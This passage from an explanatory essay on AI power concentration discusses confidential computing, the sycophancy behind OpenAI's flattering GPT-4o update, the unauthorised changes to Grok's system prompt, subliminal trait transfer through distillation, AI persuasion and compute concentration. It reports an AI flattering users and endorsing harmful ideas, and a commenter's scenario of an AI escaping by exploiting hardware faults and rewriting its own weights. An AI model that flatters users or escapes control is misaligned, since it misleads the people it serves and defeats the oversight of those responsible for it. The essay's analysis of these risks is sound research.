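3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with a public list of approved versions.
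4. If they match, the device encrypts the message so that only this sealed section can open it.
5. The model answers from inside the sealed section, and the answer travels back encrypted.

Apple introduced the best-known version, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It runs on Apple's own chips, keeps no user data after answering a request, and gives staff no way to log in and read requests. Apple publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it, and the design makes it hard to route a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. Meta (2025) built a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, and in November 2025 Google released Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on its TPUs.

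Moxie Marlinspike, who has said that people don't want to run their own servers, made a hosted chatbot called Confer. It runs open-weight models in sealed hardware and encrypts stored conversations with keys that stay on users' devices. When it came out around the start of 2026, unlimited use cost about $35 a month, compared with the usual $20 for ChatGPT or Claude.

Confidential hardware slows a model only slightly. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured language models on an H100 with its confidential mode on and off, and the loss of speed was below 7% for most typical requests and nearly zero for large models. Most of the loss came from encrypting data on its way to and from the chip, which takes little time compared with running a large model. Batching still works, since many users can share one sealed section. The engineering is a bigger burden, because staff can't inspect a failing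 request and every software update needs a new public fingerprint.

The protection has gaps:

- The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer. For Apple and Google, the manufacturer and the operator are the same company.
- An attestation proves which program is running, not that the program is harmless. Somebody competent has to read the code.
- A person with physical access may be able to break the seal. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack using equipment that cost less than $1,000. By spying on the connection between processor and memory, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, which let them forge attestations. They also undermined the checks for Nvidia's chips.

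Intel and AMD do not intend their products to stop physical attacks. That is reasonable when the threat is a hacker on the internet, but less reassuring when it is the operator, who has physical access to the machines. Still, tampering with machines one by one is slow and risky, and it would be much harder to hide than a database search. Sealed hardware therefore makes mass surveillance difficult, even if it can't rule out an attack on a few machines.

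In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that the same hardware can run safety checks, so an operator could detect misuse without routine human access. Tetali also lists open problems, including appeals, security incidents and software updates. For example, if a sealed classifier wrongly bans someone, nobody at the company can read the conversation to correct the mistake unless the user hands it over.

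### Computing on encrypted text

With homomorphic encryption, the user would not have to trust the hardware at all. The server works on encrypted numbers without ever decrypting them. If E(a) and E(b) are the encrypted forms of two numbers, it can compute

E(a) + E(b) → E(a + b)
E(a) × E(b) → E(a × b)

and send back an encrypted result that only the user can open. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle the whole of it can run this way. In practice, each encrypted number is far larger than the original, and every operation adds a little random noise that the server must periodically clear away at great expense. The steps in a model that are neither additions nor multiplications need approximations.

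In *THOR*, Jungho Moon and colleagues (2024) ran BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million weights, on an encrypted passage of 128 tokens. The run took a little over ten minutes on one data-centre chip, or about five seconds per token. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the 27-billion-weight model that fits on a gaming card would need about 20 minutes per token. A hundredfold speedup would cut that to 12 seconds, but a 500-token reply would still take about 100 minutes.

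Ordinary homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove which model the server ran, so an operator who couldn't read a question could still answer it with a cheaper model. For now, the method suits small calculations on very sensitive data, such as checking a password against a list of stolen ones.

### Which of these powers come with hosting

Recording, changing and refusing are separable, as the remedies show, although the argument from visibility combines them into one consequence of owning the servers. An operator has no technical need to store conversations, let staff read them or train on them, and large customers have already negotiated an end to much of this. The readable text that exists for a moment while the model works is harder to avoid, but sealed hardware can hide even that from most of the operator's staff, using a few per cent more computing. Operators keep seeing what users write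 mainly because it is the default and because it helps them catch criminals, sell advertisements, offer memory and improve their products, so this is structural concentration only in the weak sense.

An operator's power to alter answers is harder to remove, but sealed hardware can expose its use. If the fingerprint covers the weights, the system prompt and the safety software, the operator can't secretly give one researcher a worse model. It could still publish a version with a rule that weakens certain answers for everyone, but outsiders could then find the rule and object, as they did in June.

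None of these measures changes who can refuse service or turn off a closed model. A bank with zero data retention, its own encryption keys and a perfect attestation would still have lost access to Fable 5 on June 12, along with everyone else.

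## How a few design decisions reach many users

A model's developer has to decide how it behaves when the user hasn't said what they want, including how bluntly it corrects a mistake, which sources it relies on and what it says about abortion. These defaults apply in every conversation with the model, including those on another company's servers.

### Five decisions made for everyone

The developer picks the text for the first stage of training, which largely determines what the model knows and how well it handles each language. In post-training, the developer rewards the kind of answer it wants, as described in a document that OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. The system prompt can change the model's behaviour without any training. The operator also decides which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and brought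 it back for paying users only after many of them protested.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | How fast a change reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | research and data teams | months, with the next newly trained model |
| Post-training | a specialised team, using ratings from graders and users | weeks to prepare, a day or two to roll out |
| Behaviour document | a few authors, with approval from senior staff | only when later training applies it |
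| System prompt | a product team, sometimes one employee | minutes or hours |
| Which model answers | product managers and executives | minutes or hours |

The table is approximate because companies rarely publish how many people take part. Anthropic is a partial exception, since the constitution it published in January 2026 names Amanda Askell as primary author and credits a few colleagues with large contributions. Many other people commented on it.

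The quickest changes to make are also the easiest to undo. A company can restore an old system prompt within an hour, but a bias from the training data may persist through every later model built on the same base.

### One answer in a thousand

ChatGPT users sent 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, a change that altered one answer in a thousand would alter 2.5 million answers a day.

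That estimate is probably too low for late 2026. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August, up from 700 million a year earlier, but Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still gives 2.5 billion as OpenAI's latest official daily message count. If messages have grown at the same rate as users, the change would alter about 3.6 million answers a day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first.

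On the 2025 figures, an average user sends about 25 messages a week, or 1,300 a year. If the altered answers fell at random, the chance of getting at least one within a year would be

1 − 0.999^1300 ≈ 73%

The average user would get one or two altered answers and would have nothing to compare them with. A newspaper can also reach millions, but its readers all see the same page, and critics can quote it. Altered answers are scattered across private conversations, and only the operator can see them together. The operator could also choose which answers to alter. It could change every answer about one local election and still affect far fewer than one in a thousand answers overall.

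### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that unintentionally made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. In its first statement, reposted by Longterm Wiki, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that a single default could not suit all of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it replied with slogans praising hunger.

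OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each of the model's answers on a number of reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and popular with users, and training favours the high scorers. In simplified form, with two signals:

reward = w₁ × main signal + w₂ × user feedback

The developer chooses w₁ and w₂, which set how much each signal counts. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real ones.)

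The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had built a test for flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update.

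OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. OpenAI has since promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

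The incident shows how far a small group's design decisions can reach, since the group changed the manner of a system with half a billion users in two days. It also shows that people can control a model's defaults without knowing what effects those defaults will have. The group did not get the result it wanted, and millions of users' clicks helped push the model towards flattery.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

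On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone edited the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

xAI said that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that it broke the company's policies. Whoever made it had got around the usual code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It did not say who was responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*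 notes that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved either.

The May incident was the second such case in three months. In February, Grok's system prompt had included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed that on an unauthorised change too. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after the second case.

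Publishing the prompt helps because outsiders can read the instructions and object. But they have to trust that the server uses the published prompt, and they can't learn anything about post-training from it. Internal review protects a company only against its own staff, since the reviewers would presumably approve a change the owner wanted.

The public found out about both 2025 incidents because the changes had obvious effects. Users noticed flattery in ordinary conversation, and a reply about South Africa was plainly out of place to someone asking about baseball. An instruction that made Grok only slightly more favorable to one party, and only in answers about politics, might have lasted much longer. The known cases show how easily a change can spread, but they are poor evidence that people will notice one.

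### Applications, fine-tuning and distillation

A developer's choices also affect people who have never used its chatbot. Companies build customer service tools, tutoring programs and search engines on the same few models, and these products keep the model's default behavior unless their makers override it. Many operators let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model until the operator retires it, so a sudden change like the April update need not affect them immediately.

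Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular job, changes the habits it targets but also leaves much of the model's other behavior unchanged. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared two of Meta's Llama models, one of which could also read images and was derived from a text-only version. When both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

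Distillation can pass on habits from one company's model to another's, besides helping followers to catch up. Much of this is straightforward, since a student that learns from a teacher's answers will pick up its opinions and turns of phrase. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported something stranger, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how such an experiment works:

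1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and throw out any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a copy of the original model on the numbers that remain.
4. They ask the copy for its favourite animal.

The copy outputs "cat" much more often than before, although its training data contains no mention of cats. If a political leaning could be passed on this way, a company that filtered its training text carefully might still end up with another developer's slant in its model.

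Later work suggests the effect is real but fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also requires that the add-on's size, called its rank, be neither too low nor too high. In their test with wolves, the original model mentioned the animal in 8.9% of replies. After training, this rose to 50.4% at the best rank, but only if the model was given the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, it was 12.9%.

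Two papers from October 2026 point to a wider effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new tasks it tested, including summarising text, though its strength varied a lot. A preference for whales spread through summaries almost perfectly, while one for giraffes did not spread at all. These tests also used LoRA, so they don't contradict Nief and colleagues' main finding. The paper also offers a way to block the effect without harming the student's performance.

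The evidence on transfer between different models is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals and found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between models with different starting points and designs, but these had only 160 million to about a billion weights, far fewer than a commercial model. For now, ordinary copying of answers is a much better reason than hidden signals to expect one developer's choices to appear in another's model.

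### Shared rankings

If many people rely on one model, they also lose the benefit of a second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that this can make decisions worse even when the shared model is better than the judgement it replaces. In the paper's basic setup, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

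An invented example shows how sharing can do harm. Two candidates are equally good and one is bad. A firm's own ranking puts the bad candidate first 10% of the time, second 20% and last 70%. The algorithm never puts the bad candidate first, but does put them second 29% of the time and last 71%. A firm's chance of hiring the bad candidate is then:

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
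|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 14% | 15% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.5% | 14.5% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 14.5% chance of a bad hire, compared with 14% if both had kept their own rankings. Only the firm that hires second is harmed, because it gets the algorithm's second choice, including any mistakes in the ranking, rather than a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates.

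Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen in a broad class of ranking models. The losses in their worked cases are small. In one case with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, with two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4%. The result depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing the algorithm makes no difference, and under another it can help. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

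An applicant whom one employer misjudges can usually try another, but if all employers use the same model, the next one will make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 language models, 60 real résumés and 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms judged independently at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none. When the firms used various models, about 20% still got none.

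Even a perfect system would probably have rejected some of that 20% as unsuitable for the job. Kim and colleagues also found that sharing a model can benefit some applicants. When each firm could make only one hire and kept making offers until it filled the job, a shared model gave the applicants who found work a better match with their preferences, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose.

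### Do different models make different mistakes?

According to the argument from shared design, a few models shape what millions of people read. Critics can answer that people have several developers to choose from, but that choice helps less if the developers' models are similar.

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time; random picks would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. If that continues, the best models' remaining errors will become more alike as the models improve.

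A test of Colombian law gave a similar result in October 2026. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Random guessing is a rather weak standard for comparison, though. Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so students who don't know the answer also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others. Their finding that accurate models agree more could partly reflect this, because when a strong model errs, it picks only the most plausible wrong answers.

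### Time is a river

Open questions have no correct answer that would lead models to respond alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 such questions to more than 70 models, with 50 attempts per question. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists pointed in the same direction, with a score of 1 meaning the same direction. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while answers to the same question from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average.

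Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "with bold, eye-catching". In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most of them called it a river. Jiang and colleagues worry that people who read such answers every day will start to think alike.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that Jiang and colleagues used the wrong comparison. Two answers to the same question share a subject and a format, so they will look more alike than answers to different questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of pairs still scored above 0.8, the level they treated as the original paper's main sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study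 passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison.

The repetition of the metaphor itself is harder to dismiss. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river, compared with about 90% in the original data. They point out that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and that people can get more varied answers by changing the prompt. For the missing human comparison, Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers on creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

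Models from different companies seem to be more alike than people are, though how much more is still unclear. But nobody decided that models should describe time as a river, and this kind of sameness may impoverish a culture without giving anyone power over it. It becomes a matter of power when somebody can choose the common answer and that answer changes what people believe.

### Changing people's minds

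*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues in total.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. An August 2024 version, which Hackenburg and colleagues think is the same size, shifted them by 8.6. The two versions differ in their post-training. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much compute would add only about 1.6 points, so the change in post-training made about as much difference as a hundredfold increase in compute would. The experiment doesn't show whether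 OpenAI intended to make the model more persuasive.

A month after a single conversation, 36–42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained, which would leave about four points of a ten-point shift. Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

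Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model with 8 billion weights to choose more persuasive replies. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the older GPT-4o. Persuasive ability is therefore not confined to the companies with the most chips. A campaign group could have a persuasive model, but it would still have to get people to talk to it, whereas OpenAI already has a billion users.

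The model in these experiments openly argued for a position, but influence can also be less obvious. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people. Participants wrote a short essay on a subject such as standardised testing or the death penalty while a program suggested biased ways to continue their sentences. In the first experiment, their views ended up nearly half a point closer on a five-point scale to the position the program favoured than the views of people who wrote alone. This happened even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Most participants thought the program was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

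Party loyalty does not seem to protect users much from a model's political bias. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans talked to a politically biased model and then gave opinions and divided up a budget. Both groups moved towards the model's bias, even when it went against their own party.

Warnings have reduced AI's influence on people's views in some experiments but not in others. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an American experiment with 2,144 people, run in December 2025 and January 2026, in which ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read that it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning helped. But when Williams-Ceci's team told people that the autocomplete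 program was biased, their views shifted just as much as without the warning. People may find it easier to resist an argument they recognise as one than words that appear in their own half-written sentence.

None of these studies followed people who use a model every day for years. The effects of repeated exposure might add up, or people might learn to discount what the model says. Other influences would also compete with the model, which rarely happens in an experiment. Still, the studies make it reasonable to think that whoever sets the defaults of a popular model could shift opinion by a few points on subjects that most people have not thought much about.

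### Command without consent

A developer that shapes a model's behaviour gains influence over its users, and can also have the model do work for it. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that this will concentrate power, because a developer has far more ways to control an AI than an employer has to control staff. Pope sorts these methods of control into three groups.

- Prompting. An employer can offer money, argue or threaten, but staff remember lies and can complain. A developer controls everything that a model sees and can secretly try thousands of messages until one works.
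- Training. Schools and governments try to shape people's values and mostly do it badly, because they control only a small part of anyone's experience. A developer chooses all of a model's training data, decides what to reward and can test the result in millions of situations.
- Direct intervention. A developer can change a model's internal calculations while it works, as Anthropic planned to do with its steering vectors. An employer who tried something similar on a worker's brain would go to prison.

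Pope expects these methods to improve quickly. Researchers can restore a model to its exact earlier state after each experiment, and a method that works on one copy works on all of them. Spending $50 million to make a model perfectly obedient could be a bargain if the model runs in a million copies, though nobody would spend that much on a single worker.

Even dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can resist. Soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can work slowly and engineers can resign. If models do the work, a ruler needs only the few people who run the models. Pope describes the result as a society in which the rich and powerful can turn money directly into "extremely loyal intelligence". His examples include a government that has a model read all its citizens' messages and decide whom to imprison. He thought GPT-4 was already capable enough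 for this and the main obstacle was collecting the messages.

Companies might refuse to help such a government. But Stanley notes that big companies have historically accommodated authoritarian governments, and a refusal by a few executives is easier to overcome than one by thousands of employees.

A commenter on Pope's essay objected that an AI as capable as a person would be harder to contain than a person, because it could exploit the many faults in the computers it runs on and, if humans can rewrite its weights, could rewrite them itself. Pope accepted that the possibility of escape counts against his view, but thought his other points outweighed it. He argued that an AI's wants come almost entirely from its training data, so developers can avoid training it to want to escape. He also expected simple training methods to keep working on much more capable models. If an AI did escape, control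 would pass from a few humans to a machine, which would do little to reassure people who worry about concentrated power.

### Where the designers' control is weaker

Users can also shape what a model writes. Someone can ask for five metaphors that avoid rivers, or for harsh criticism of a plan, and the model will usually comply. According to Pope, a model tends to follow whichever control technique somebody applied to it last, which is often the user's prompt. But users can correct only what they notice, and Williams-Ceci's participants noticed very little. The operator can also override the user's prompt by running a filter after it.

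Rival models also provide a fairly good defence against one company's deliberate slant. The edit to Grok's prompt had no effect on ChatGPT or Claude, and anyone who compared the three models' answers would have seen the difference. Rivals are less useful against errors and habits that all the models share, because a second model is likely to give the same answer as the first.

People can also retrain an open-weight model to remove a behavior they dislike. Fine-tuning with LoRA is cheap enough for a university or a small company, and the original developer can't undo the change. Most users will never retrain a model, so they will depend on the choices of whoever does. Even so, hundreds of groups could be making those choices instead of a handful.

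Finally, the developer's methods are less precise than Pope supposed. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An earlier Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), reported more success with older models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. But training a model on cases like those in the test improved its test score without improving its behaviour in separate audits.

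This matters more for Pope's argument than for the everyday influence of defaults. A developer that wants hundreds of millions of ordinary answers to favour it slightly can train and test on ordinary questions, where its methods work best. Someone who wants a model to replace soldiers or police needs it to obey in crises, which are rare and unlike the training data. A model might then fail to carry out an order, but it could just as easily carry out one it should refuse. Soldiers who won't fire on a crowd usually have a reason that other soldiers may share. A refusal caused by a training failure may have no such reason behind it, and the developer can try to correct it in every copy the following week.

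## Whether open weights spread power or move it to the owners of chips

People who retrain an open-weight model can escape its developer's choices, but they still need chips to run it. Supporters of open weights think a free copy gives people real independence, while Amodei thinks free copies mostly give power to whoever has the most chips.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on July 24, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, while the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese developers. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies that had signed it by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and Meta. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend.

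The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect more competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They say customers could keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue that a few closed models create single points of failure and can go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas many people can examine an open model. They admit that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

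Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about his two main worries. He fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for conquest or repression, and it could do that with a model it trained in secret and never published. He also fears cyberattacks and biological attacks, but the people who plan those are rarely legitimate businesses. He asked for three other measures:

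- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- stopping industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

His first measure relies on the same premise as his claim about concentration. He wrote that, because of the scaling laws, China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. In August Amodei applied this reasoning to companies and argued that open weights "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". The signatories partly concede this, since they ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, which free weights alone would not provide.

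Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells a closed model. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia gains when many organisations train and run models and none of them is strong enough to design its own chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave rent out the chips that a downloaded model needs. If Amodei is right about where the power goes, much of it would go to companies that signed the letter.

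### The same weights on different numbers of chips

Suppose everyone has the same weights. What someone can do with them then depends on how many copies they can run and for how long. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Compare that with an organisation that has a single server of eight H100s:

1,743,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 218,000

The server would need about 25 years to do what OpenAI's fleet does in an hour. Epoch AI's margin of error puts the ratio anywhere from 156,000 to 273,000, so the gap is very large even at the low end. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) includes a separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, that gives a similar figure for the fleet, 1.64 million.

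OpenAI could not put its whole fleet on one job, because about half of it was serving customers. But even 1% of the fleet would be about 2,200 times what the small organisation has.

The ratio compares chips' peak arithmetic, which is a poor guide to how many AI agents they can run. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis replays real programming jobs and counts how many agents a system can handle at once at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip for its GB300 system, which links 72 chips, and 1.4 per chip for the older H200. Eight H200s could run about 11 agents. Epoch AI counts a chip of the newer generation as roughly 2.5 H100s, yet on this test it ran 41 times as many agents as an H200. Some of the improvement probably comes from linking so many chips, so a buyer of eight would miss part of it. If so, small owners are at a greater disadvantage than the ratio suggests.

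In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, based on the high-bandwidth memory shipped through 2027. A company with a tenth of that memory could run 3 million to 17 million agents. An organisation with 1/218,000 of that company's memory could run 15 to 78.

The same estimate also gives supporters of open weights an argument. With efficient open models, the memory could run billions of agents, which might be enough for much of humanity to have one. Chip ownership wouldn't have to be equal, as long as the owners were willing to rent their chips out.

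A developer can also run its model on the chips that trained it, which gives it another advantage over someone who downloads the model. *Counting AGIs* quotes Amodei's prediction that a developer could reuse its training resources to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Such predictions rest on the fact that generating a fragment of text takes about a third as many operations as training on one. At equal efficiency, the same chips could therefore generate three times as many fragments as they processed in training, in the same time. If training took five months and 30 trillion fragments, the chips could run nearly 700,000 copies, each generating ten fragments a second. Real chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the true number would be lower, but still far more than 11.

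### Which owners gain

Amodei described the people with the most chips as "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". The companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic may fit that description better than the two labs do, because the labs can use those chips only as long as their contracts last and the owners honour them. Google is in a stronger position because it owns its chips.

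Chips can limit even a developer that gives its weights away. Within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had too few chips to serve them, according to Aspiring for Intelligence's *Open Weights, Many Winners*. Other hosts could not take the overflow until Moonshot released the weights. Z.ai, another open-weight developer, is building its own one-gigawatt data centre. The newsletter also quotes Lin Qiao, who runs the hosting company Fireworks, as claiming that a tenfold fall in cost leads to a hundredfold rise in use. If that is right, total spending on running models rises tenfold, and much of the money goes to chip suppliers. Qiao sells hosting and was speaking loosely, but spending on compute has so far risen as prices have fallen.

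### Chips that buy faster progress

The gap could widen if AI systems do AI research, because owning more chips would then mean faster progress as well as more work. On July 28, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison lists some reasons to take the concern seriously: Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, OpenAI had its Sol model cut the cost of serving users by 20%, and Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a very small model.

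OpenAI's 20% saving shows why a large fleet makes such research more worthwhile. If half of the company's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were serving users, the improvement would free about 170,000 for other work. An organisation with eight chips would have to do the same research to free fewer than two.

Extra copies probably bring diminishing returns, since they duplicate each other's ideas and have to wait for experiments, which also need chips. A simple way to represent this is:

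ratio of research speeds = (ratio of chips)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower β means that extra chips help less. Nobody knows its true value, so the table uses several. The table compares OpenAI with the eight-chip organisation and with SpaceXAI, which had the least compute of the five large developers in Epoch AI's data.

| β | OpenAI's speed relative to eight chips | OpenAI's speed relative to SpaceXAI |
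|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 467 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 40 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.1 | 3.4 times | 1.1 times |

Small organisations would fall far behind in research unless the returns diminished very steeply, but the large developers would stay fairly close to one another. The compounding argument is therefore better at explaining how a few companies would pull away from everyone else than how one of them would come to lead the others.

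AI 2027 forecast in 2025 that by the end of 2027 the leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed. On that forecast, the company could do more research in a week than human researchers could do in many years, if experiments kept pace with the AIs' thinking.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes this dependence on chips as partly reassuring. When OpenAI announced in 2016 that it planned to be open, critics feared that anyone with a copy of a powerful model could become a frontier developer. In practice, people with open weights can use a model but mostly lack the compute to improve on it. That makes a dangerous race among thousands of developers less likely, but also leaves users dependent on the few developers that can still make progress. Users don't have to match those developers' research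 as long as somebody with a large fleet of chips keeps publishing weights.

### A way out and a limit on prices

Chip counts measure how much work someone can do, but power over other people also depends on whether those people can go elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer by itself, whereas a customer using an open-weight model can take the same model to another host, so a refusal works only if every owner of suitable chips joins in. The hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, but other owners have millions of H100-equivalents. Terms like those of Kimi K3 reduce the choice of hosts somewhat, but anyone with a private server doesn't need a host.

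This is a good answer to Amodei's point about chips. Chips are scarce but largely interchangeable. The owner of a data centre can raise its prices but can't easily stop a particular person from using a particular model, whereas Anthropic could do so with Fable 5. Konwinski objects to that kind of control even when a company uses it with good intentions. After Anthropic reversed its plan to secretly weaken some answers, he wrote that the underlying problem was the company's assumption that the decision belonged to it.

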